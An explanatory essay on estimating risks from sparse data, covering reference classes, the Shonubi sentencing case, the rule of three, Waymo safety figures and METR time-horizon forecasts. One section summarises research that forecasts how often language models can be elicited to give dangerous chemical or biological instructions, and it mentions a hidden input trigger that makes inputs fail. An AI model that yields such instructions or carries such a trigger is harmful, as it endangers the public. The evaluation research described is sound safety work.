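Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are basic. On this view, the deployment has a risk of 12% given no human approval and 2.5% given Alder, but no single risk apart from such conditions. This describes the table accurately, but the insurer still has to set one premium. Thorn objects that Hájek's scepticism about inferring probabilities from frequencies depends on peculiarities of Reichenbach's account.

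### Relevance against sample size

Roth and Tolbert point out that if a life insurer counted only past customers who matched a new one in every respect, it would have none to count. The insurer has to include people who differ from the new customer, and it can choose them in many ways. The number of matching cases shrinks quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of deployments in the register.

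Suppose the true risk of the new deployment is 12%. The overall rate of 5% is then seven points too low, and adding more deployments of every kind would not correct it. The insurer could instead use the 20 deployments in which Alder's agents acted without approval, but with only 20, chance alone typically moves the rate by about seven points (√(0.12 × 0.88/20) = 0.073). The two rates are therefore about equally unreliable. The five deployments with all three features are even less useful, because at a 12% risk they would have no incidents about half the time.

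Ideally, dividing the class further would not change the rate. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called such a class homogeneous, but Roth and Tolbert note that finite data can never confirm that a class is homogeneous, because the rate would have to stay the same under every possible division. The class of all inputs in world B is not homogeneous. Its failure rate is 1%, but inputs with a certain trigger always fail, and no individual input has a 1% risk.

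Knowing the causes would show which features matter. Suppose investigators found that incidents happened when agents took actions that a person would have stopped. The relevant feature would then be human approval rather than the developer's name. Alder's overall rate is low because only 20 of its 200 deployments ran without approval, compared with 280 of the other 800. Among deployments without approval, Alder's rate was 10% and the rate for other developers was 12%. The insurer could ignore the developer and use all 300 of these deployments as a large, relevant class.

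Investigators might also discover a feature that the register does not record. If most of the 36 incidents came from a faulty payment tool that the new deployment does not use, the 12% estimate would be much too high, and no way of dividing the table would have shown this.

### A smuggler's seven earlier trips

In one American case, a prison sentence depended on a quantity that judges could only estimate from other cases. *United States v. Shonubi* (Cardamone, 1993) recounts that on 10 December 1991, customs officers at New York's JFK airport stopped Charles Shonubi, who had flown from Nigeria. In detention he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His passport recorded five trips, but his absences from work matched eight, and he could not have afforded the tickets on his $12,000 salary as a toll collector. The trial judge and the appeal court both concluded that he had smuggled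 heroin on all eight trips.

Federal guidelines based Shonubi's sentence on the total quantity of heroin, including heroin from uncharged related trips. For a defendant with no criminal record, *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997) gives ranges of 78 to 97 months for 400 to 700 grams and 151 to 188 months for 3 to 10 kilograms.

Nobody knew how much Shonubi had carried on the seven earlier trips. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months. The appeal court rejected this calculation in 1993. Cardamone wrote that there was no proof that Shonubi had carried the same amount each time, and that the law required "specific evidence", such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

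Weinstein then held a long hearing with several statisticians. The prosecution supplied the weights of heroin seized from 117 other Nigerian balloon swallowers arrested at JFK over the same period. The average was 432.1 grams, close to Shonubi's load, but estimates of his total still varied widely.

| Method | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Count only the heroin found | 427.4 g |
| Multiply it by eight | 3,419.2 g |
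| Draw seven loads at random from the 117, repeat 100,000 times, and add the last trip | 99% chance of at least 2,518 g, 75% chance of over 3,140 g |
| Start with the smallest of the 117 loads and rise steadily to 427.4 g | 1,930 g |
| The same, with slower learning | 1,479 g |
| For each trip, multiply a low estimate of the load by the chance that he carried heroin | 2,110 g |

The government's expert, David Boyum, made the random draws, treating the 117 as Shonubi's reference class. The defence's expert, Michael Finkelstein, objected that trips might differ systematically. Smugglers may carry more as they gain experience, and officers may be more likely to catch those with large loads. The arrested smugglers would then have carried more than a typical beginner. Weinstein replied that beginners practised by swallowing grapes, so their loads need not have been much smaller. The data did not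 show how many trips each smuggler had made, so nobody could test whether loads grew with experience. Boyum also drew the seven loads independently, as though seven different people had made the trips. If one smuggler's loads tend to be similar, large and small loads cancel out less, and the range of likely totals should be wider.

Weinstein settled on a total between 1 and 3 kilograms. The appeal court had required an increase for perjury. With that increase, the sentencing range was again 151 to 188 months, and he again imposed 151.

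The appeal court reversed him in 1997. Newman held that specific evidence had to concern what Shonubi himself had done, which ruled out records of 117 other people. The 427.4 grams was also an estimate, but it came from weighing the heroin in a random sample of four of Shonubi's own 103 balloons. The other smugglers were not a random sample of his trips. Newman was also cautious because the guidelines set the same punishment for uncharged conduct as for conduct of which a jury had convicted the defendant. He left open whether courts could use statistics alongside some specific evidence.

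In *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein (1997) then imposed a sentence of 97 months, 54 fewer than before. He thought the shorter sentence was just but the rule behind it was mistaken, because American courts generally admit any relevant evidence and have no special category of "specific" evidence.

An estimate of 427.4 grams is almost certainly too low, because it assigns no heroin to seven trips on which the court accepted that Shonubi had smuggled some. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, statisticians who later reanalysed the data found that a total above 3 kilograms was uncertain, because a few extreme loads strongly affected the result, but they put the total above 1 kilogram even on the reading most favourable to Shonubi. The choice of method therefore mattered much more for the 3-kilogram threshold than for the 1-kilogram one.

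### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001) contrast this class with heroin couriers in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class*. Colyvan and Regan later described the reference class problem as uncertainty about which statistical model to use. An ordinary confidence interval does not include this uncertainty. In the invented register, the 95% interval is roughly 0.3% to 4.7% for Alder's deployments and 8.3% to 15.7% for those without human approval. These intervals do not overlap, although the new deployment belongs to both classes.

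Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing which cases to count undermines mathematical measures of the strength of legal evidence. A common measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a DNA match, the second probability depends on how common the profile is in the chosen population. If 1 person in 10 has the profile in one group and 1 in 100 million has it in another, switching groups changes the ratio by a factor of ten million. Allen and Pardo hold that nothing in nature determines which group is right, so the measure is arbitrary.

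Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, concedes that the problem is everywhere. He denies that researchers who use such models assume there is one correct class that can be found without judgement. Experts can also present figures for several classes. In a Florida murder case, a DNA expert gave separate figures for African Americans, Caucasians and Southeastern Hispanics, because the killer could have belonged to any of these groups. I find Nance's answer more convincing, because a choice that requires judgement can still be made for good reasons. If every reasonably defensible class leads to the same decision, nobody has to choose between them.

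Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, argues that the problem arises only if courts try to infer a verdict on one person from a group's rate, which they do not have to do. Narrowing the class does not help, because a class that describes one person completely has only one member, and statistics about it are no longer general. He regards the demand for specific evidence as a moral and political choice to hold people responsible for their own actions rather than their group's. This is a good answer to Weinstein's complaint that the rule had no basis, but it does not help the insurer. A court can refuse to punish someone for an unproven quantity of heroin, but an insurer who refuses to use group rates must still set a premium or turn the customer away.

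### Choosing classes by how well they predict

James Franklin proposed in 2011 that the right class is the one defined by all the features the data show to be relevant. If developer, task and human approval are all relevant, the insurer is left with five deployments and no incidents.

Edward Cheng, a law professor, had suggested in 2009 that courts treat the choice of class as statisticians treat the choice of a model. A model should fit the data without also fitting random variation. One way to balance the two aims is the Akaike information criterion,

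AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of rates that the analyst estimates and L is the probability of the recorded outcomes according to those rates. A better fit lowers the AIC, and every additional rate raises it by 2. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest value.

A class with n deployments and m incidents contributes m ln(m/n) + (n − m) ln(1 − m/n) to ln L. Adding up the contributions of the classes in the invented register gives these results.

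| How the analyst divides the deployments | Rates (k) | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 397.0 | 399.0 |
| Alder or another developer | 2 | 393.2 | 397.2 |
| Invoices or another task | 2 | 394.1 | 398.1 |
| Human approval or none | 2 | 357.4 | 361.4 |
| All three features at once | 8 | 354.7 | 370.7 |

Dividing the past cases by all three features fits best, but the improvement over dividing by human approval alone is too small to justify six more rates. Human approval alone has the lowest AIC, so the insurer would use the 12% rate. In Shonubi's case, a model based on toll collectors would do worse than one based on Nigerian couriers at JFK.

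Cheng's proposal gives both sides in a dispute a test they can repeat. But it can compare only recorded features, so it could not have shown whether smugglers carry more on later trips. If the register had no column on human approval, dividing by developer and task together would give the lowest AIC, 396.8. The insurer would then rely on the 20 past deployments in which Alder's agents paid invoices. None of those deployments had an incident, so she would put the risk at 0%, although 15 of the 20 had the human approval that the new deployment lacks.

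### Two models that disagree about many cases

Roth and Tolbert distinguish finding one person's probability from building a model that assigns a probability to everyone. Two models that predict which patients will return to hospital may be equally accurate and match the actual return rates in every group the hospital has checked, yet assign many patients quite different risks. Roth and Tolbert show that the hospital can use this disagreement to improve at least one of the models.

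The hospital starts with the patients for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points. It splits them into two groups by which model assigns the higher risk. Suppose the group for which model A's prediction is higher contains 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and A's average prediction for them is 30% while model B's is 10%. The hospital then checks how many of them returned. If 12% did, A's average was 18 points too high, so the hospital lowers A's predictions for this group by 18 points. This reduces A's squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 0.18² × 0.1, or about 0.003, across all 10,000 patients.

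The models' averages for the group differ by more than five points, so at least one model must be wrong about the group, whatever the actual rate. The hospital repeats the procedure until large disagreements are rare. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

The hospital needs a random sample from the population for which it will use the models, with outcomes for everyone in the sample, including patients who did not return. The necessary number grows roughly as

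√E × ln(1/δ)/ε^3.5,

where E is the models' initial squared error, δ is the accepted chance that the procedure fails, and ε is the tolerated disagreement. In Roth and Tolbert's example, E is 0.1 and both δ and ε are 0.05, which gives about 34,000 people. The final models then agree to within five points on 95% of cases. The formula omits a constant factor, so 34,000 is only a rough guide. The number does not depend on how many features describe each person, so the hospital can use detailed records without needing a larger sample.

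Estimating the risk of rare harms requires far more data. A tolerance of five percentage points is too wide to distinguish one model's estimate of a 0.1% risk of an incident from another's estimate of 4%. With a tolerance of half a point and an initial squared error of 0.01, the formula gives about 34 million cases. The AI Incident Database could not provide even a small suitable sample, because it does not list uses in which nothing went wrong.

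Two models can also agree and both be wrong. In world B, two models that assign every input a 1% risk agree with each other and match the overall failure rate. If someone built a third model that took the trigger into account, it would expose the error.

Roth and Tolbert accept that their procedure cannot settle an individual case. After it ends, the models' predictions may still differ widely for up to 5% of people, and any particular patient could be one of them. The procedure could not have begun for Shonubi, because nobody had weighed the heroin from any of his seven earlier trips.

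## Records with few failures or none

If each deployment had a 5% risk of an incident, 20 deployments would pass without one 36% of the time. An insurer who relies on 20 past deployments without an incident, as in the invented register, would put the risk at 0% when it could be 5%.

### The rule of three

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

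(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 20 deployments fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 14%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when the number of trials, n, is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended to doctors in 1983. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, a doctor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 patient in 500 will have one. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten requires ten times as many trials, still with no failures.

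Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a different formula in the 18th century. According to his rule of succession, if an outcome occurred in s of n trials, the probability that it will occur in the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If none of the n trials failed, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next one will fail.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
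| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% |

The bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the record at the chosen confidence level. Laplace's figure is an average over all possible rates, assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. That assumption may suit something wholly unfamiliar, but it works badly when we already know something about the risk. For example, after ten losing lottery tickets, Laplace's method gives the next ticket a 1 in 12 chance of winning, which is much too high for a typical lottery.

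A few failures also give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. Suppose a company had three accidents last year. If accidents occur independently at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the expected number were 0.6, three or more accidents would occur in only 2.5% of years, and if it were 8.8, three or fewer would occur in 2.5% of years. Six accidents this year would be double last year's count but only weak evidence that the rate had risen. With an unchanged rate, nine accidents over two years would split at least as unevenly as three and six about half the time.

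### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some systems need to be more reliable than any feasible test could confirm. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that passenger aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

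Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If it fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of such a record is e^(−λt₀). Littlewood and Strigini treat every value of λ as equally plausible before the test, which gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀) afterwards. The chance of a further t hours without failure is then

∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion further hours, engineers would need a billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

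Littlewood and Strigini concede that these starting beliefs are unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They therefore ask what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to give a program a 50% chance of running for a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, she would already have to put the chance at 46% before the test, so nearly all of her confidence must come from something other than the test.

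Evidence of a program's reliability could come from the developer's past successes, but those are usually few. If a method has produced five sufficiently reliable programs out of five, the rule of succession still gives a 14% chance that the next one will fall short. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system, testers had to run the software for 22 times the average time between failures to bring that average to 289 units of running time, and for 70 times the average to bring it to 1,054.

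Some complex systems have proved extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such reliability is possible, but point out that engineers could know of it only after long use. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

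### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

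That is the best case. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, among others, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated exactly, and it matters little for the 8.8 billion miles, because the approximation is good with 96 deaths.

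On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting large numbers of cars onto the roads in the first place. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. Most types of airliner have had few accidents, but regulators have to approve a new type before it has a record.

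Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. It considers its mileage too low to compare death rates.

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 crashes where 58 were expected. The interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. The record therefore leaves Waymo's rate uncertain by a factor of 14, but it is strong evidence that the rate is below the human one, provided the figure of 58 is about right.

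Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities because none occurred there. The rule of three gives a different upper limit on the crash rate in each city, depending on how many miles Waymo drove there.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes expected of human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's 95% upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
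| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The result for Los Angeles is convincing, and the one for Austin only just excludes the human rate. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

### Who the human drivers are

Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The comparison group includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars, so it is suitable for comparing Waymo with existing traffic but doesn't show whether a Waymo car is safer than an alert driver in a new car. An insurance study covering 25 million miles also compared Waymo with newer cars. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than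 for recent models, so the choice of group made little difference in that study.

Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. An empty taxi also has no occupants who could be injured. On the other hand, people fail to report many crashes to the police, and Waymo's serious-crash figure for human drivers does not correct for this, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

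Waymo's researchers produce most of this evidence, although outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. The journalist Andrew J. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Even a small omission would matter with so few serious crashes. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report and marks the case "unknown" until then, so one late report could raise the count from three to four.

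The reported reduction has grown over time. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* summarises a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo's researchers, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo later reported 92% fewer over 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave 94% over 220 million. If the human rate was about 0.21 per million miles each time, the figures of 92%, 94% and 95% all correspond to about three crashes. The percentage seems to have risen because the cars drove another 100 million miles without a fourth serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about 21 over that distance.

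### When conditions change

The rule of three holds only if the next trial is like the earlier ones. Waymo's cars have changed repeatedly over the 271.3 million miles, and the company combines all versions of its software because splitting the record would leave too few crashes to analyse.

If each new version instead had to establish its own record, it would have to drive about 14 million miles (3/0.21) without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it had a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. The fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week when its total passed 170 million, so this would take three to four weeks if every car used the new version. Driving 275 million miles without a death would take more than a year, and Waymo would probably have updated the software again by then.

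Most of the software stays the same after an update, so discarding the earlier record each time is too strict, but an update can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. How much of the old record still counts depends on what the update changed and what caused the earlier crashes, neither of which appears in the mileage or the crash total. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to approve each version.

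The surroundings can change too. None of the cities in Waymo's record has much snow, so no number of miles there would bound the crash rate in a blizzard. Strigini agrees that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally false, but he still finds the calculation useful. If a record is too short to support a claim even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Ten failures from one fault

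A Poisson interval also assumes that failures occur independently. Suppose a fleet of taxis has ten collisions in a year. If the collisions were independent, the interval is 4.8 to 18.4 expected collisions per year. But if all ten happened on the same evening because of one faulty map, the record contains only one independent event. The interval for one event is 0.025 to 5.6 expected events per year, and if each such event causes ten collisions, the interval for collisions becomes 0.25 to 56 per year.

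The two cases also lead to different forecasts. The last two rows of this table are based on the assumptions that the past year was typical and that nobody removes the cause.

| | Ten separate causes | One fault, ten collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions on record | 10 | 10 |
| 95% interval for expected collisions per year | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.25 to 56 |
| Chance of no collisions next year | 0.005% | 37% |
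| Chance of 20 or more next year | 0.3% | 26% |

More generally, if λ independent faults occur in an average year and each causes M failures, the variance of the yearly total is λ times the average of M². The variance is 10 × 1² = 10 for ten separate collisions and 1 × 10² = 100 for one cluster of ten, so the standard deviation rises from about 3 collisions to 10. Even the larger figure assumes that future clusters will be no larger than ten. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a single event in which about 700 agents took part.

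Clustering can also weaken a record with no failures. A thousand runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the runs took place on ten days, and whatever might make the system fail affects every run on the same day, the company has observed only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the chance of a bad day is then 26%.

Shared causes also make backup systems less useful than they appear. Two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million if their failures were independent. But suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each program independently fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each still fails on one input in 1,000, but they fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining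 the programs improved reliability, but much less than independence would imply.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

If a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all, the rule of three puts the requests' success rate below about 0.3%. Out of 100,000 similar requests, between zero and about 300 could succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues get more information from a test of this size by measuring how close each request came to succeeding.

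A language model's output is partly random, so a request that it refuses once may work on the hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and rank the requests by score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the score exceeded by one request in n rises in a straight line with log n, once n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of n.

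For example, suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of 1 in a million for the top request in 100, and 1 in 10,000 for the top request in 1,000. The quantity −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in n, so the top request in 10,000 would succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the top request in 100,000 about once in 60. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the figure for the top request in 1,000 had been 1 in 20,000, the forecast for the top request in 100,000 would have been about once in 160.

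Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly with Claude models from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

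The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve was also more likely to give false reassurance, since it underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method.

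Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled many complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that signalled such instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

Other researchers have tried to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. Its method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for this change when estimating how often the original model would give them. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral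 Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several related methods and notes that direct testing becomes too imprecise when behaviour is rare and severe.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, but they did not test this. Their forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would cover six. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking would have been too expensive.

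A straight line through the ten highest scores also cannot reveal a cause that is absent from the test. If one request in 50,000 contained a trigger like the one in world B, a test of 1,000 requests would miss it 98% of the time. The forecast would then be based entirely on requests without the trigger, even if the line fitted them well.

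## Extending a trend into the future

A gambler can work out that two dice show a seven more often than an eight by counting the ways to roll each, but nobody can count the ways a person might die. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wanted to estimate such chances from records instead. *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*, his exchange of letters with the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz between 1703 and 1705, contains both his plan and an objection that still applies to every trend line.

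Bernoulli imagined records in which a young man outlived an old one in 1,000 pairs and died first in another 500. He would conclude that a young man is twice as likely to outlive an old one as to die first. He had also proved that with enough observations he could be as sure as he liked that the observed ratio was close to the true one.

Leibniz replied that nature has habits, "born from the return of causes", but that they hold only in general. New diseases keep appearing, so no number of past deaths can determine the future death rate. He also argued from geometry that infinitely many curves pass through a comet's recorded positions, so those positions alone do not determine its path.

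Bernoulli conceded that if diseases multiply, people must make new observations, and that anyone who used current figures from London or Paris to judge how long the ancients lived would be badly wrong. He thought that a fifth point on the same parabola as the first four strengthens the case for a parabola, because it rules out all the curves that pass through the first four points but miss the fifth. But he admitted that the inference would be weak without assuming that the true curve is simple. Leibniz accepted that an estimate from experience would be good enough in practice.

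A trend forecast assumes that the causes of past values will continue in much the same combination. The forecaster treats the changes between successive values as exchangeable, so that last year's growth can be used to estimate next year's. The values themselves are not exchangeable, because a trend depends on their order.

### Three forecasts from one series

In January 2026 METR (2026) published revised time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, based on 228 tasks. The most capable model in the table was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d days, the leading model t days later should reach

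320 minutes × 2^(t/d).

The table gives three values of d, depending on the year in which the trend starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The largest forecast is almost five times the smallest. Choosing a starting year poses the same problem as the insurer's choice of reference class, because a later start gives more relevant data but fewer models. The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which widens the range of forecasts to 10 to 211 hours.

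The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR re-evaluated the same models on its larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to doubt the fastest rate. He used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. In his estimates, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so more than two of the six doublings between it and Opus 4.5 fell within the easy range. Claude 3.7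 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, already past that range. From there to Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled every 113 days, which would give a forecast of 50 hours, though a rate based on two models is unreliable.

The growth rate is still better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If people need twice as long for every task as METR believes, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Forecasting when models will reach a given horizon requires both figures, and with a doubling time of 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon moves the date by about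 five months. The growth rate would also be distorted if METR's stronger contractors had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

The shape of the curve remains uncertain. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that grows faster than an exponential. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in early data would imply very different ceilings. Leibniz made a similar point about a comet, whose observed positions fit many different paths. For example, an exponential that doubles every 131 days and an S-shaped curve that starts out at the same growth rate but levels off at 100 hours can both pass through a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. At every earlier date they differ by less than 6%, which METR could not detect. By November 2027,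 the exponential reaches 255 hours and the S-shaped curve reaches 73.

A forecaster choosing between them would need to know what has driven the growth. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that METR's graph does not show how developers achieved the improvements. He suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. If he is right, the trend depends on how much more improvement such tools can bring, and data-centre growth is a poor guide to it.

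### Why the outcome was hard to read

All three forecasts for November 2026 were above 16 hours, the limit beyond which METR calls measurements with these tasks unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When a model solves nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length beyond those of the tasks, and that length depends on the curve's slope. If a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is 16 hours with a slope of β = 1 and 23 hours with β = 0.8.

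Small choices in the analysis therefore matter most for the newest models. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, and those of the early 2024 models did not change, the fastest doubling time was about 92 days instead of 89. The forecast for November 2026 then falls from 93 hours to about 66, because the error affected both the starting point and the growth rate.

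Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The lower end is below the estimate for its predecessor, and the upper end is above two of the three forecasts for nine months later.

Once a series reaches a benchmark's ceiling, we can't tell how high it has gone, but we still have some information about when it got there. Starting from 320 minutes, the three trends reach 16 hours in mid-April, mid-June and early October 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on 8 May, which favours the fastest trend. This evidence is weak because the same tasks soon afterwards produced three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

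METR's next measurements came out on 20 November, almost exactly a year after Opus 4.5. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, continues by saying that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success takes judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

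Continued exponential growth counts against a sudden stop, but it is not enough to decide between the forecasts of 19, 37 and 93 hours. A horizon measured on new tasks is also a slightly different quantity from the one in the January table, as GPT-5's 55% rise showed. A fair test of the three forecasts would run both Opus 4.5 and the latest models on the new tasks and compare their results.

### People who respond to the trend

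Leibniz worried about new diseases, which appear whether or not anyone is keeping records. Trends in human affairs can also break because people react to them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of past correlations to predict the effects of a new policy. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, but this pattern depended on people not expecting the inflation. If a government let prices rise to create jobs, workers and firms would build the expected inflation into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would not appear. The Lucas critique applies whenever the people whose behaviour produced the data would act differently under the conditions of the forecast.

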